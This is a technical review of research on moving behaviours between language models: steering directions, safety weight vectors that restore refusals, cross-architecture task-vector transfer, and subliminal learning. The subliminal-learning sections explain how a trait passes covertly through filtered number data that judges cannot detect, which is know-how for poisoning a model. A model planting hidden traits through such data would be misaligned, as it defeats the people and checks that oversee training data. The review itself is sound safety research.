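The carried tool has lost most of its second coordinate. It points 46 degrees away from the target's own tool if A is the identity. If we add prompts that vary along the second coordinate until X′X = diag(100, 100), S multiplies both coordinates by 0.909. The carried tool becomes (0.545, 0.727), and c rises to 0.91.

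In this second case, the carried tool points in exactly the right direction, because both coordinates have shrunk equally. Steering would work perfectly after rescaling, even though c is below 1. The score therefore counts harmless shrinking as a loss. The same is true of the bound that Armstrong and colleagues prove for the angle θ between the carried and native tools:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖·‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

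Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any direction, so κ is large when A stretches the tool much less than it stretches some other direction. With κ = 1, the bound is 57 degrees in the first example, where the true angle is 46 degrees, and 25 degrees in the second, where the true angle is 0. With κ = 3, the bound rules out no angles unless c is above 0.94.

Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was lowest for sentiment, at 0.45. The refusal direction reached 0.67, and the correctness direction reached 0.71 on ARC and 0.68 on TruthfulQA. In the refusal runs, recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. Average coverage for refusal was 0.46 with the arithmetic map, 0.88 with the ordinary-question map and 0.995 with the map that included all the task prompts.

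These correlations come mostly from differences between sets of fitting data. When every refusal direction went through the ordinary-question map, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs (−0.05), although average recovery ranged from 12% to 81% depending on the target. Coverage scores are also hard to compare across tools. With ordinary questions, average coverage was similar for ARC (0.58) and TruthfulQA (0.64), but recovery was 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA.

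Another measure is more useful for choosing a source. Armstrong and colleagues inserted mapped source activations into the target on ordinary prompts and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. With the ordinary-question map, choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised mean refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

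### High coverage does not create a correspondence

Coverage, c, depends on the source's activations, the source's tool and the penalty λ. For a fixed λ, replacing the target with an unrelated network leaves c unchanged, even though nothing useful can transfer. Armstrong and colleagues choose λ by how well the map predicts held-out target activations, so an unrelated target would probably result in a larger λ and a lower c. But a high c still shows only that the data were adequate if a linear correspondence exists.

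They tested that assumption and found some support for it. A more flexible kernel map improved R² by only about 0.05, and linear maps fitted on small neighbourhoods of similar prompts predicted no better than one global map. For refusal, the kernel map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54%, the same as the linear map, which suggests that missing data was the main limit. But the tests of linearity used ordinary questions. Two models could correspond linearly on those questions and still differ on dangerous requests, where their developers trained them separately.

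The flexible-map objection also applies to the task prompts, because they come as a harmful set and a harmless set. A refusal direction built in the target from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97%, and the carried direction recovered 103% in the same comparison. A map that had only rebuilt the target's own direction would therefore do about as well.

The controls do not rule this out, because the random source directions went only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. They show that this map does not turn arbitrary directions into refusal, but they don't test the map that produced the 102% figure. The 88% recovery with prompts from other datasets does not rule it out either, because those prompts also came in harmful and harmless sets. A better control would send random source directions, and directions computed from randomly relabelled prompts, through the map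 whose fitting data included the task prompts.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the refusal result shows a corresponding mechanism in the two models. The 54% result, from the map that learned from ordinary questions, is better evidence for this than the 102% result, because that map had no set of harmful prompts to learn from and random source directions sent through it had no effect. Syed's controls failed, so other directions carried between models may not be as specific.

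The correctness results are harder to explain as rebuilding, because the candidate answers used to fit the map were not labelled as correct or incorrect. Armstrong and colleagues also looked for a correctness direction in the target by taking the main direction of variation in the same unlabelled answers. On ARC, that direction scored below the no-tool baseline, while the direction carried over from the source recovered 88%, so the source's labels supplied something that this method could not find. The carried direction performed about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. With task prompts, the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools also transferred between chat and base models, recovering 93% to 101% on average. That test excluded refusal because base models do not refuse reliably.

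Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by fitting their maps only on neutral text, 12,800 full or half sentences from Wikipedia. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts used for truthfulness and sentiment. Steering directions carried through them still kept 44% to 93% of the native effect. Averaged over the six model pairs for each concept, the maps fitted sentiment texts better than truthfulness texts (R² of 0.32 and 0.18), and the sentiment directions kept more of their effect (75% and 58%). That agrees with the coverage account, but within truthfulness, the two model pairs with the best fit kept the least of the effect.

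They also compared the carried directions with directions computed from randomly relabelled texts. In 10 of the 12 cases, the carried direction was closer to the target's own direction than at least 95% of the random ones were. The exceptions were the two sentiment directions carried into Gemma, which had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own. These two still produced about 70% of the native steering effect, and they could hardly have done so by reconstructing Gemma's direction.

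## When can safety training be moved by copying weight changes?

Besides using activations, researchers can transplant a behaviour by copying a weight change, or task vector. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023):

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" defines a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its pretrained weights. Task arithmetic means adding or subtracting these vectors. The paper showed that adding several task vectors to the pretrained model produced one model that could handle all the tasks, and that subtracting a vector for toxic text made a model write less of it. The vectors in each sum came from models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

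### Why the starting weights matter

Consider a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The function relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative inputs. Both f(2) and f(−2) equal 2. If fine-tuning doubles the first unit's output weight, f(2) becomes 4 and f(−2) stays at 2.

Swapping the two units gives a copy that computes the same f, but its first unit responds to negative inputs. In the copy, the same weight change gives f(2) = 2 and f(−2) = 4. If positive inputs were dangerous requests and f measured the tendency to refuse, the change would strengthen refusal in the original and cause over-refusal in the copy. A layer with ten hidden units has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so two separately trained networks are very unlikely to have their units in the same order by chance.

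Averaging the two networks also fails. Their input weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested for this kind of failure in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They made two copies of a network at different points in training, trained the copies on the same data in different orders, and measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results. For most of their image classifiers, the error rose along the line if the copies split at the very start of training but not if they split slightly later, so a short period of shared early training was enough to keep the copies compatible. Models fine-tuned from the same language model share all of its pretraining, which is a good reason to expect weight changes to transfer between them.

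In *Git Re-Basin* (2023), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested whether reordering one network's hidden units to match another's could make up for separate training. In very wide image classifiers, they could then average two separately trained networks without raising the loss. Averaging narrower networks still raised the loss, so reordering did not remove every mismatch.

### Restoring safety within a lineage

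In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a weight change from a related model to restore refusals that specialised fine-tuning has weakened. This safety vector, Δ, is the difference in weights between an aligned model and a copy whose safety training has been weakened. To keep other skills out of Δ, they compute it with an approximation in which the model's outputs change linearly with its weights.

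They then scale Δ in two steps before adding it to the specialised model. The first step sets its overall size relative to the change that specialisation made, Δ_task:

α = 0.1 · ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ‖

If Δ_task has size 20 and Δ has size 0.5, α is 4, so this step enlarges the safety vector. The second step shrinks it in layers where it might interfere with the specialised skill:

new weights in layer i = θ_i + α · exp(−s_i) · Δ_i

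The score s_i measures how far the two changes overlap. Each change reads from certain directions in the layer's input and writes to certain directions in its output. If each change has only one reading direction and one writing direction, s_i is proportional to the cosine between the reading directions times the cosine between the writing directions, so it is zero if either pair is perpendicular. A score of 1 keeps 37% of the safety vector in that layer.

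Wu and colleagues tested three specialised models built on Llama-3-8B. The table gives percentages for the version of EnchTable that changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. RESTA is an earlier method based on ordinary task arithmetic.

| Measure | Coding model | Maths model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, before | 80.2 | 47.1 | 10.9 |
| Unsafe answers, RESTA | 2.0 | 4.2 | 23.3 |
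| Unsafe answers, EnchTable | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Task score, before | 67.4 | 59.7 | 73.7 |
| Task score, RESTA | 61.6 | 44.3 | 61.7 |
| Task score, EnchTable | 64.4 | 59.6 | 73.8 |

RESTA made the medical model less safe, so a shared lineage does not guarantee that a safety vector will work. (The medical model's 10.9% is the average of its four benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues give that average as 8.3%.)

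EnchTable's scaling may have helped by making the safety vector large enough to have an effect, rather than for the reason its design suggests. When Wu and colleagues added the vector to the coding model without scaling, the model's task scores did not change at all and 80.6% of its answers were unsafe, so the unscaled vector was probably too small to matter. They removed both scaling steps together, so we can't tell from their test whether shrinking the vector in overlapping layers adds anything. The vector's strength clearly matters, since raising the constant in the first formula from 0.1 to 0.12 made the coding model slightly safer, but raising it further made the model less safe again.

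The main results do not include an over-refusal score. The task scores would fall if the models refused coding problems or medical exam questions, but not if they refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. The repaired models gave unsafe answers less often than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (3.0%), the aligned model that Wu and colleagues used as their benchmark. Without an over-refusal score, it is unclear whether the repaired models became better at recognising danger or simply refuse more.

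Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, package the safety change as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to many fine-tuned versions of one model. Each change to a weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes about 0.5 million numbers at the size they use, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted change. They build and apply the adapter in three stages:

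1. They attach it to a weakened copy of an aligned model and train it to reproduce the aligned model's safe answers, while preserving ordinary answers.
2. They keep the 70% of layers whose activations grow most on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones.
3. They attach it to a fine-tuned model and adjust one strength per layer, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples.

The third stage trains the target on examples of the behaviour, so the full method is not strictly a transplant. But copying the weights accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four fine-tuning tasks, the share of harmful answers on one benchmark was 49.6% before repair, 36.0% with every strength fixed at 1, and 34.6% after adjustment.

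Across five models and four tasks, such as sorting news stories and judging film reviews, fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers from 32.2% to 39.9%. SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%, and task accuracy hardly changed (90.06% before and 90.12% after). The reduction ranged from 4.4 percentage points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Harmful output fell after repair by both judges' measures, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. A classifier trained on one of the benchmarks still labelled about a third of the repaired Qwen2.5-7B models' answers as harmful. The second judge, the language model Qwen3.5-Flash, counted 11 harmful answers among 2,400, down from 80 before repair. Wang and colleagues give no over-refusal score and list excessive refusal among the things that still need checking.

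Both methods worked in several model families, but each team extracted a separate safety change for each family, a restriction that Wang and colleagues state explicitly. The results are therefore not evidence that a safety change transfers between families.

### Converting a weight change for another model

For a target with different pretraining, the weight change has to be converted first. Reordering hidden units may not be enough, because the residual stream can also differ by a rotation. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, propose THESEUS, which fits a separate pair of rotations for each weight matrix:

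1. Fine-tune the source and subtract its original weights to get the change τ_A in each matrix.
2. Run the same inputs through the two pretrained models, and record the activations that enter and leave each matrix.
3. Use the Procrustes formula to fit a rotation Q_in from the source's incoming activations to the target's, and a rotation Q_out for the outgoing ones.
4. Convert the change: τ_B = Q_out · τ_A · Q_inᵀ.
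5. Add α·τ_B to the target's weights, choosing the strength α on labelled validation data.

The formula in step 4 works from right to left. Q_inᵀ converts the target's input into the source's coordinates, τ_A computes the change the source would make, and Q_out converts that change back into the target's coordinates. If the target is wider than the source, the rotations place the source's space inside the target's without altering lengths or angles. If the target is narrower, they keep only the part of the source's space that fits.

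In the two-unit example, fine-tuning changes the output weights by τ_A = (1, 0). In the original network, the input 2 produces hidden activations (2, 0) and the input −2 produces (0, 2). In the copy, these activations are swapped, so Q_in swaps the coordinates of τ_A to give τ_B = (0, 1). Adding τ_B doubles the copy's second output weight, which gives f(2) = 4 and f(−2) = 2, as in the fine-tuned original.

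Rinaldi and colleagues mostly tested THESEUS on image classifiers, averaging accuracy over eight tasks such as reading traffic signs and recognising textures. They also transferred a summarisation skill between two versions of T5, a language model, and scored the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries. Recovery here is measured against full fine-tuning, which serves as the native effect.

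| Target | Untouched | With THESEUS | Fully fine-tuned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, different pretraining data | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 47% |
| Wider, different pretraining data | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 34% |
| Wider and deeper | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 32% |
| T5, summarisation | 10.5 | 14.4 | 28.2 | 22% |

In controls for the wider target, filling the missing entries of the source's change with zeros gave 58.5%, and a random change gave 59.0%. A random change sent through the fitted rotations gave 58.9%, compared with 66.6% for the real change converted using the same 160 images. The rotations alone did not supply the skill, so the gain came from what the source had learned.

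Rinaldi and colleagues' explanation of why THESEUS beats similar methods is less convincing. With 64 images, THESEUS reached 66.6%, while a baseline that aligned each layer's inputs and outputs separately reached 63.3%. They attribute the difference to THESEUS's joint objective for inputs and outputs. But as they describe the two methods, both use the same rotations and conversion formula, so some other implementation detail must explain the gap.

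They also took T5-3B's skills in judging whether one sentence follows from another and moved them to the smaller T5-Large. After they trained a new classifier on T5-Large's activations, average accuracy was 84.1% with the transplant and 76.8% without it. Full fine-tuning reached 87.9%. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so this test shows that the transplant made the activations more useful, but not that it transferred the complete behaviour.

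### Using gradients as well as activations

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* proposes a related method, BiCo, based on how fine-tuning produces a task vector. In ordinary gradient descent, one training step changes a weight matrix by

−η · g · xᵀ

where x is the activation entering the layer, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. The task vector is the sum of these changes. BiCo therefore fits Q_in on activations, as THESEUS does, but fits Q_out on gradients.

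If two models differed by an exact rotation, activations and gradients would give the same Q_out. Real models match only approximately, and gradients give more weight to the parts of the output that affect the task. In a test with 100 images, the untouched target scored 62.2%. Aligning only the inputs gave 61.2%, aligning only the output gradients gave 70.5%, and aligning both gave 79.7%.

Two other methods work on the weights more directly. TransFusion, from *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), applies the idea of *Git Re-Basin* to task vectors: it finds a reordering that matches the units of the two pretrained models, then reorders the task vector in the same way. GradFix, from *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport* (2026), deletes some entries of the task vector without reordering it. It computes the target model's gradient on a few labelled examples and keeps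 only the entries whose sign would reduce the target's loss.

In the swapped network, GradFix could delete the misplaced change to the first unit but could not move it to the second. GradFix also needs a random-vector control more than the other methods do, because some of its improvement could come from the target's own gradient instead of the source's skill. If we take any random vector and keep only the entries that reduce the target's loss to first order, adding a small amount of the result will reduce that loss.

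Two teams compared these methods on transfers between the same pair of image models, which have identical architectures but different pretraining data. Methods that needed examples used five per class. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Tests by THESEUS's developers | Tests by BiCo's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched target | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Source's change, copied unchanged | 60.6 | 54.2 |
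| TransFusion | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| GradFix | 73.3 | 70.8 |
| THESEUS | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| BiCo | not tested | 80.0 |
| Fully fine-tuned target | 92.3 | 92.9 |

Copying the weight change without converting it achieved almost nothing in one set of tests and did damage in the other. Sharing an architecture therefore does not make up for having different starting weights. The two results probably differ because the changes were applied at different strengths. Rinaldi and colleagues chose the best strength, α, on validation data, so they could make a harmful change very small, whereas BiCo added its converted change at full strength. This difference may also have lowered THESEUS's score in the second set of tests.

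BiCo recovered 58% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. With a wider target and 100 images, it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5%, compared with 61.5% for THESEUS and 92.9% for full fine-tuning. But computing its gradients requires the correct answer for every fitting example. For refusal, that would mean supplying safe answers to harmful prompts, so the maps would already contain information about the behaviour. Sending a random task vector through the same maps would show how much that information contributes, but the main comparisons do not include this control.

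None of these experiments tested a safety behaviour. The THESEUS experiments covered classification and summarisation, while the main BiCo experiments, which also tested TransFusion and GradFix, covered only classification. Recovering half of an improvement in accuracy can be useful, but a model that gained only half of the intended refusals would still answer many dangerous requests. Refusal also has to be selective, and average accuracy on eight image tasks is little evidence of selective refusal.

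### A safety vector that worked without a map

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, found an apparent exception to the need for conversion. Their method, rank-one safety injection, starts with a refusal direction computed from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and scaled to length one, ŝ. It then builds the direction into every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

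W′ = W + α · ŝ · w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the new output is

W′x = Wx + α · (w̄·x) · ŝ

The number w̄·x is the average of the values the layer would normally write. If a layer writes (3, −1, 1, 1), the average is 1, and with α = 0.5 the method adds half of ŝ. If the layer writes the negatives, the method subtracts half of ŝ. The size and sign of what the method adds therefore depend on the input and the layer, unlike in ordinary steering.

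Within a single model, the method usually increased refusals of harmful requests while only slightly reducing compliance with ordinary instructions. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while its compliance with 512 ordinary instructions fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. Compliance fell most in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%. These drops measure over-refusal directly, although ordinary instructions are an easier test than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

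The method was much less effective at repairing a model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%, and applying the method afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%. When Abu Shairah and colleagues applied the method before the same fine-tuning, the model still refused 98.6% of harmful requests.

They also copied safety vectors unchanged in both directions between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have residual streams of the same width. The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful answer on three of the six test sets.

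| Model and vector | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, unmodified | 32.3 | 7.2 | 81.2 |
| 14B, own vector | 5.0 | 1.6 | 43.9 |
| 14B, vector from 32B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 34.5 |
| 32B, unmodified | 42.0 | 18.4 | 83.3 |
| 32B, own vector | 21.7 | 12.2 | 72.6 |
| 32B, vector from 14B | 28.7 | 12.5 | 76.9 |

The 32B model's vector improved the 14B model more than its own vector did on five of the six sets, and by the same amount on DAN. On WildJailbreak, recovery was 125%, compared with 60% when the 14B model's vector was applied to the 32B model. General ability hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the vectors worked by garbling the answers.

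Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a more distinct representation of safety. That could explain why its vector is better, but not why the vector works in another model's coordinates. Similar training data alone cannot explain this either, because the models' coordinates could still differ by a rotation.

Shared weights could explain it. The developer might have built one model from the other, or given both the same starting values for some of their weights. The models' different depths do not rule this out, because a developer can make a network deeper by duplicating layers. Hidden transfer of traits through training data also appears to depend on shared starting weights. Similar training might instead have given both models a few large coordinates in the same positions. The paper has no evidence for any of these explanations and leaves the cause open.

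The selection method may also have favoured the imported vector. For each model, the researchers chose the vector that produced the most refusals without changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts beyond a set limit. The 32B model's vector met that limit in the 32B model but was not required to meet it in the 14B model. It could therefore have been more effective partly because it made the 14B model more likely to refuse in general. This remains possible because the paper does not report how often the models followed ordinary instructions with the exchanged vectors.

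Abu Shairah and colleagues did not run a random-vector control. The simplest one would add a random unit vector to the 14B model at the same strength. A stricter control would shuffle the entries of the 32B model's vector, which keeps its values but moves them to different coordinates. If the shuffled vector reduced harmful answers just as much, the original result would not show that the two models share a refusal direction. If it had little effect, the positions of the values would matter, and the next step would be to look for common ancestry in the two models' weights.

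## Do traits pass through training data only between models with the same starting weights?

A trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a source model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained the target model, the student, on the rest. The student, which had started as a copy of the teacher without the instruction, came to prefer owls too.

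*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, it did so in 91.1%. A control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers stayed at 2.9%, so training on numbers alone does not create the preference.

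*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues could not detect the trait in the numbers, even with another language model as a judge. The effect therefore seems to depend on the student's internals. Suppose loving cats makes the teacher slightly more likely to write 347. A student that learns to write 347 more often will come to love cats only if the two tendencies are also connected inside it. Transfer between two separately trained models would thus be evidence that they share some internal organisation, and obtaining that evidence would not require fitting a map between them.

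### What one training step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. It is easiest to follow for squared error. Let the teacher take one small gradient step, Δ, that lowers its loss on the trait. Let J hold the derivatives of the model's outputs on some unrelated input with respect to its weights, measured at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs on that input now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by η·JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

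Δ · (η·JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because Δ points in the direction that lowers the trait loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or, to first order, leaves it unchanged. This holds for any unrelated input.

For example, let a model's liking for cats be w₁ and its number output be a·w₁ + w₂, where a is a fixed weight in a later layer. Both w₁ and w₂ start at 0, and a is 1. Training on cats raises the teacher's w₁ to 0.1, so its number output is also 0.1. A student that takes a training step with η = 0.5 toward that output raises both its weights by 0.05, so it acquires half the teacher's liking for cats. In a student where a is −1, the same step lowers w₁ to −0.05, so the student likes cats less than before.

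The theorem requires identical starting weights and a single small step by each model. The student also gains nothing if JΔ is zero, meaning that the unrelated outputs do not respond to the teacher's change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the student's first update. The theorem does not rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. In that case the overlap can be positive or negative, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trait passes.

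Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and left three other outputs untrained. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only those three outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradient for copying the outputs and the gradient for learning digits were almost perpendicular (the mean cosine was 0.0075), but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student copied the three outputs as well as before. So in this small network, a very weak alignment was enough to pass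 on the skill.

Li and colleagues describe the same process with a kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the outputs for another. Let J_z hold the derivatives of the class outputs for a digit, and J_h those of the extra outputs for a noise image. The kernel is K = J_zJ_hᵀ, and it is large when the same weights influence both. If the two models share their starting weights and each takes one step, the student's class outputs change by

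−η·η_T·KKᵀg

where η_T is the teacher's step size and g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class outputs. Since g·KKᵀg = ‖Kᵀg‖², which cannot be negative, the change never opposes the correction that the teacher learned from the label. With different starting weights, the two factors of K no longer match and this guarantee is lost.

The kernel account also predicts that more should pass when there are more unrelated outputs to copy and when the inputs are more varied. Both predictions held in Li and colleagues' digit networks, where accuracy rose as the number of extra outputs grew from one to ten, and noise images worked better than real digits. In Qwen, number prompts led to 90.8% cat answers, random gibberish to 63.1% and medical questions to 34.3%. That order fits the second prediction, but the prompts also differ in how freely the teacher can choose an answer.

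A digit student that started with different weights from its teacher scored only 9.5%, compared with 75.2% for one that started with the same weights. Li and colleagues call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite, but their algebra shows only that transfer isn't guaranteed without them. The failure may also be specific to this set-up, because the extra outputs of two random digit networks have nothing in common, whereas two language models have both learned to predict words and numbers from human text.

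### A learned direction or accidental connections?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a single steering direction carries most of the trait in language models. Their teacher direction is the average change that an instruction such as "You love cats" makes to the model's activations on number prompts. Their student direction is the average change that training makes to the student's activations on the same prompts. The two became increasingly aligned during training, while for students trained on ordinary numbers the cosine stayed at about 0.1. Blank and colleagues then removed and added each direction:

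| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher direction while the instructed teacher writes numbers | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Steer a teacher with the direction instead of instructing it | The student acquires the preference |
| Reset the trained student's activations along the student direction to their original values | More than half of the preference disappears |
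| Add the student direction to the untrained model | The preference rises |

Blank and colleagues conclude that the direction is largely necessary and sufficient for the preference. The evidence is stronger for the teacher than for the student, because in Qwen the student direction did not fully reproduce the preference or fully remove it.

This account also explains why a trait might stay within one model. Steering a model toward cats makes it write about cats, but also has side effects on unrelated outputs, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the side effects. A student with the same internals can reproduce those side effects by learning the same direction, which also gives it the liking for cats. In another model, the matching direction would make different numbers more likely. Blank and colleagues found that Qwen's directions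 helped Qwen predict the numbers it had written under the same traits, but OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. They tested ten traits but did not train any student on another model's data.

Hadley and Gultepe suggest that these side effects are accidents of the weights. If so, the teacher turns an instruction into numbers much as a random network would. They reasoned that adding random noise to the weights should create more accidental connections and strengthen the transfer, but weaken connections based on meaning. When they gave the teacher and student the same noisy weights, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This supports their account, but noise might also make a model easier to change by any fine-tuning. Training the noisy models on text that openly praises an animal would test that explanation.

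The two accounts could both be right about the side effects, but they differ on what students learn. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering direction, and that this imitation peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had been steered. Students of instructed teachers showed no such peak, though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of direction. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction itself. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on an instructed teacher's numbers.

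A single direction also seems too simple to capture some learned skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to imitate a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, and a steering vector optimised on the task itself explained 39%. When the researchers shifted every input by half a unit, the student explained 29% but the vector only 11%.

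### Transfer between differently trained models

In early tests, traits mostly did not pass between different models. Dubiński and colleagues note that the owl preference in Cloud and colleagues' work did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They had a similar result with a teacher trained to count letters. Training on its answers to unrelated instructions raised a Qwen student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly.

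Such failures are weak evidence that transfer is impossible, because small changes in training can hide the effect even within one model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time when training updated all their weights, and 87% of the time when it updated only the smallest possible adapter. Updating all the weights also worked with 500,000 lists. With enough different examples, the preference passed under both full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that preferences do not pass under either.

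Feng and colleagues also trained a Llama student on a million of Qwen's number lists. The student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80% of theirs. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise reports much weaker transfer across models than within one.

Two models from different developers differ in many ways, so these comparisons cannot show which difference matters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these differences using versions of Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with about a billion, which share some parts of their pretraining but not others. Some published Pythia models that should have had different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the team retrained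 two models.

They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the chosen animal. Students then trained on 10,000 of the teacher's number lists, and the test measured the probability each student gave that animal as the next word. Control students trained with the same settings on numbers from the original model. A run counted as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The table shows how often runs succeeded and how many percentage points the successful students gained over their matched controls.

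| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
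| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row had far more successes than chance would produce (p = 0.00005, the smallest value the test could give). Transfer therefore does not require the same starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. But the medians cover only successful runs, and most runs between different models failed. Sharing starting weights mattered more than sharing data order in Pythia, while in OLMo sharing the corpus mattered at least as much.

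These results revise the earlier conclusion without contradicting the theorem. Identical starting weights guarantee that a small enough training step moves the model in the right direction, and they make transfer much stronger, but separately trained models can be similar enough for weak transfer. A trait passing between two models through number data therefore doesn't prove that they share starting weights. For example, hidden transfer between the two Qwen models that exchanged safety vectors without a map would not settle whether they do.

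Tang and colleagues studied base models, whereas most of the earlier work used chat models. They also measured probabilities, which can reveal a rise too small to show up in sampled answers, and they tried many training settings. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. The control students had similar damage but didn't acquire the preference, so damage alone does not explain the result. In OLMo, training hardly affected language ability.

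The signal may also be simpler in small base models. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, matching how often the teacher had used each one. Within single Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. In the larger chat models that Cloud and colleagues studied, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect. A different model might respond more easily to number frequencies than to patterns within a list. If so, the Pythia results would overstate how much transfer to expect from chat models.

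A second set of experiments tested larger models. The student continued ordinary text and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Controls used teachers fine-tuned on documents that did not mention animals. However, the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear", so the trait is not fully hidden. When the training target used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from it left almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

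### Why one direction can work better than the other

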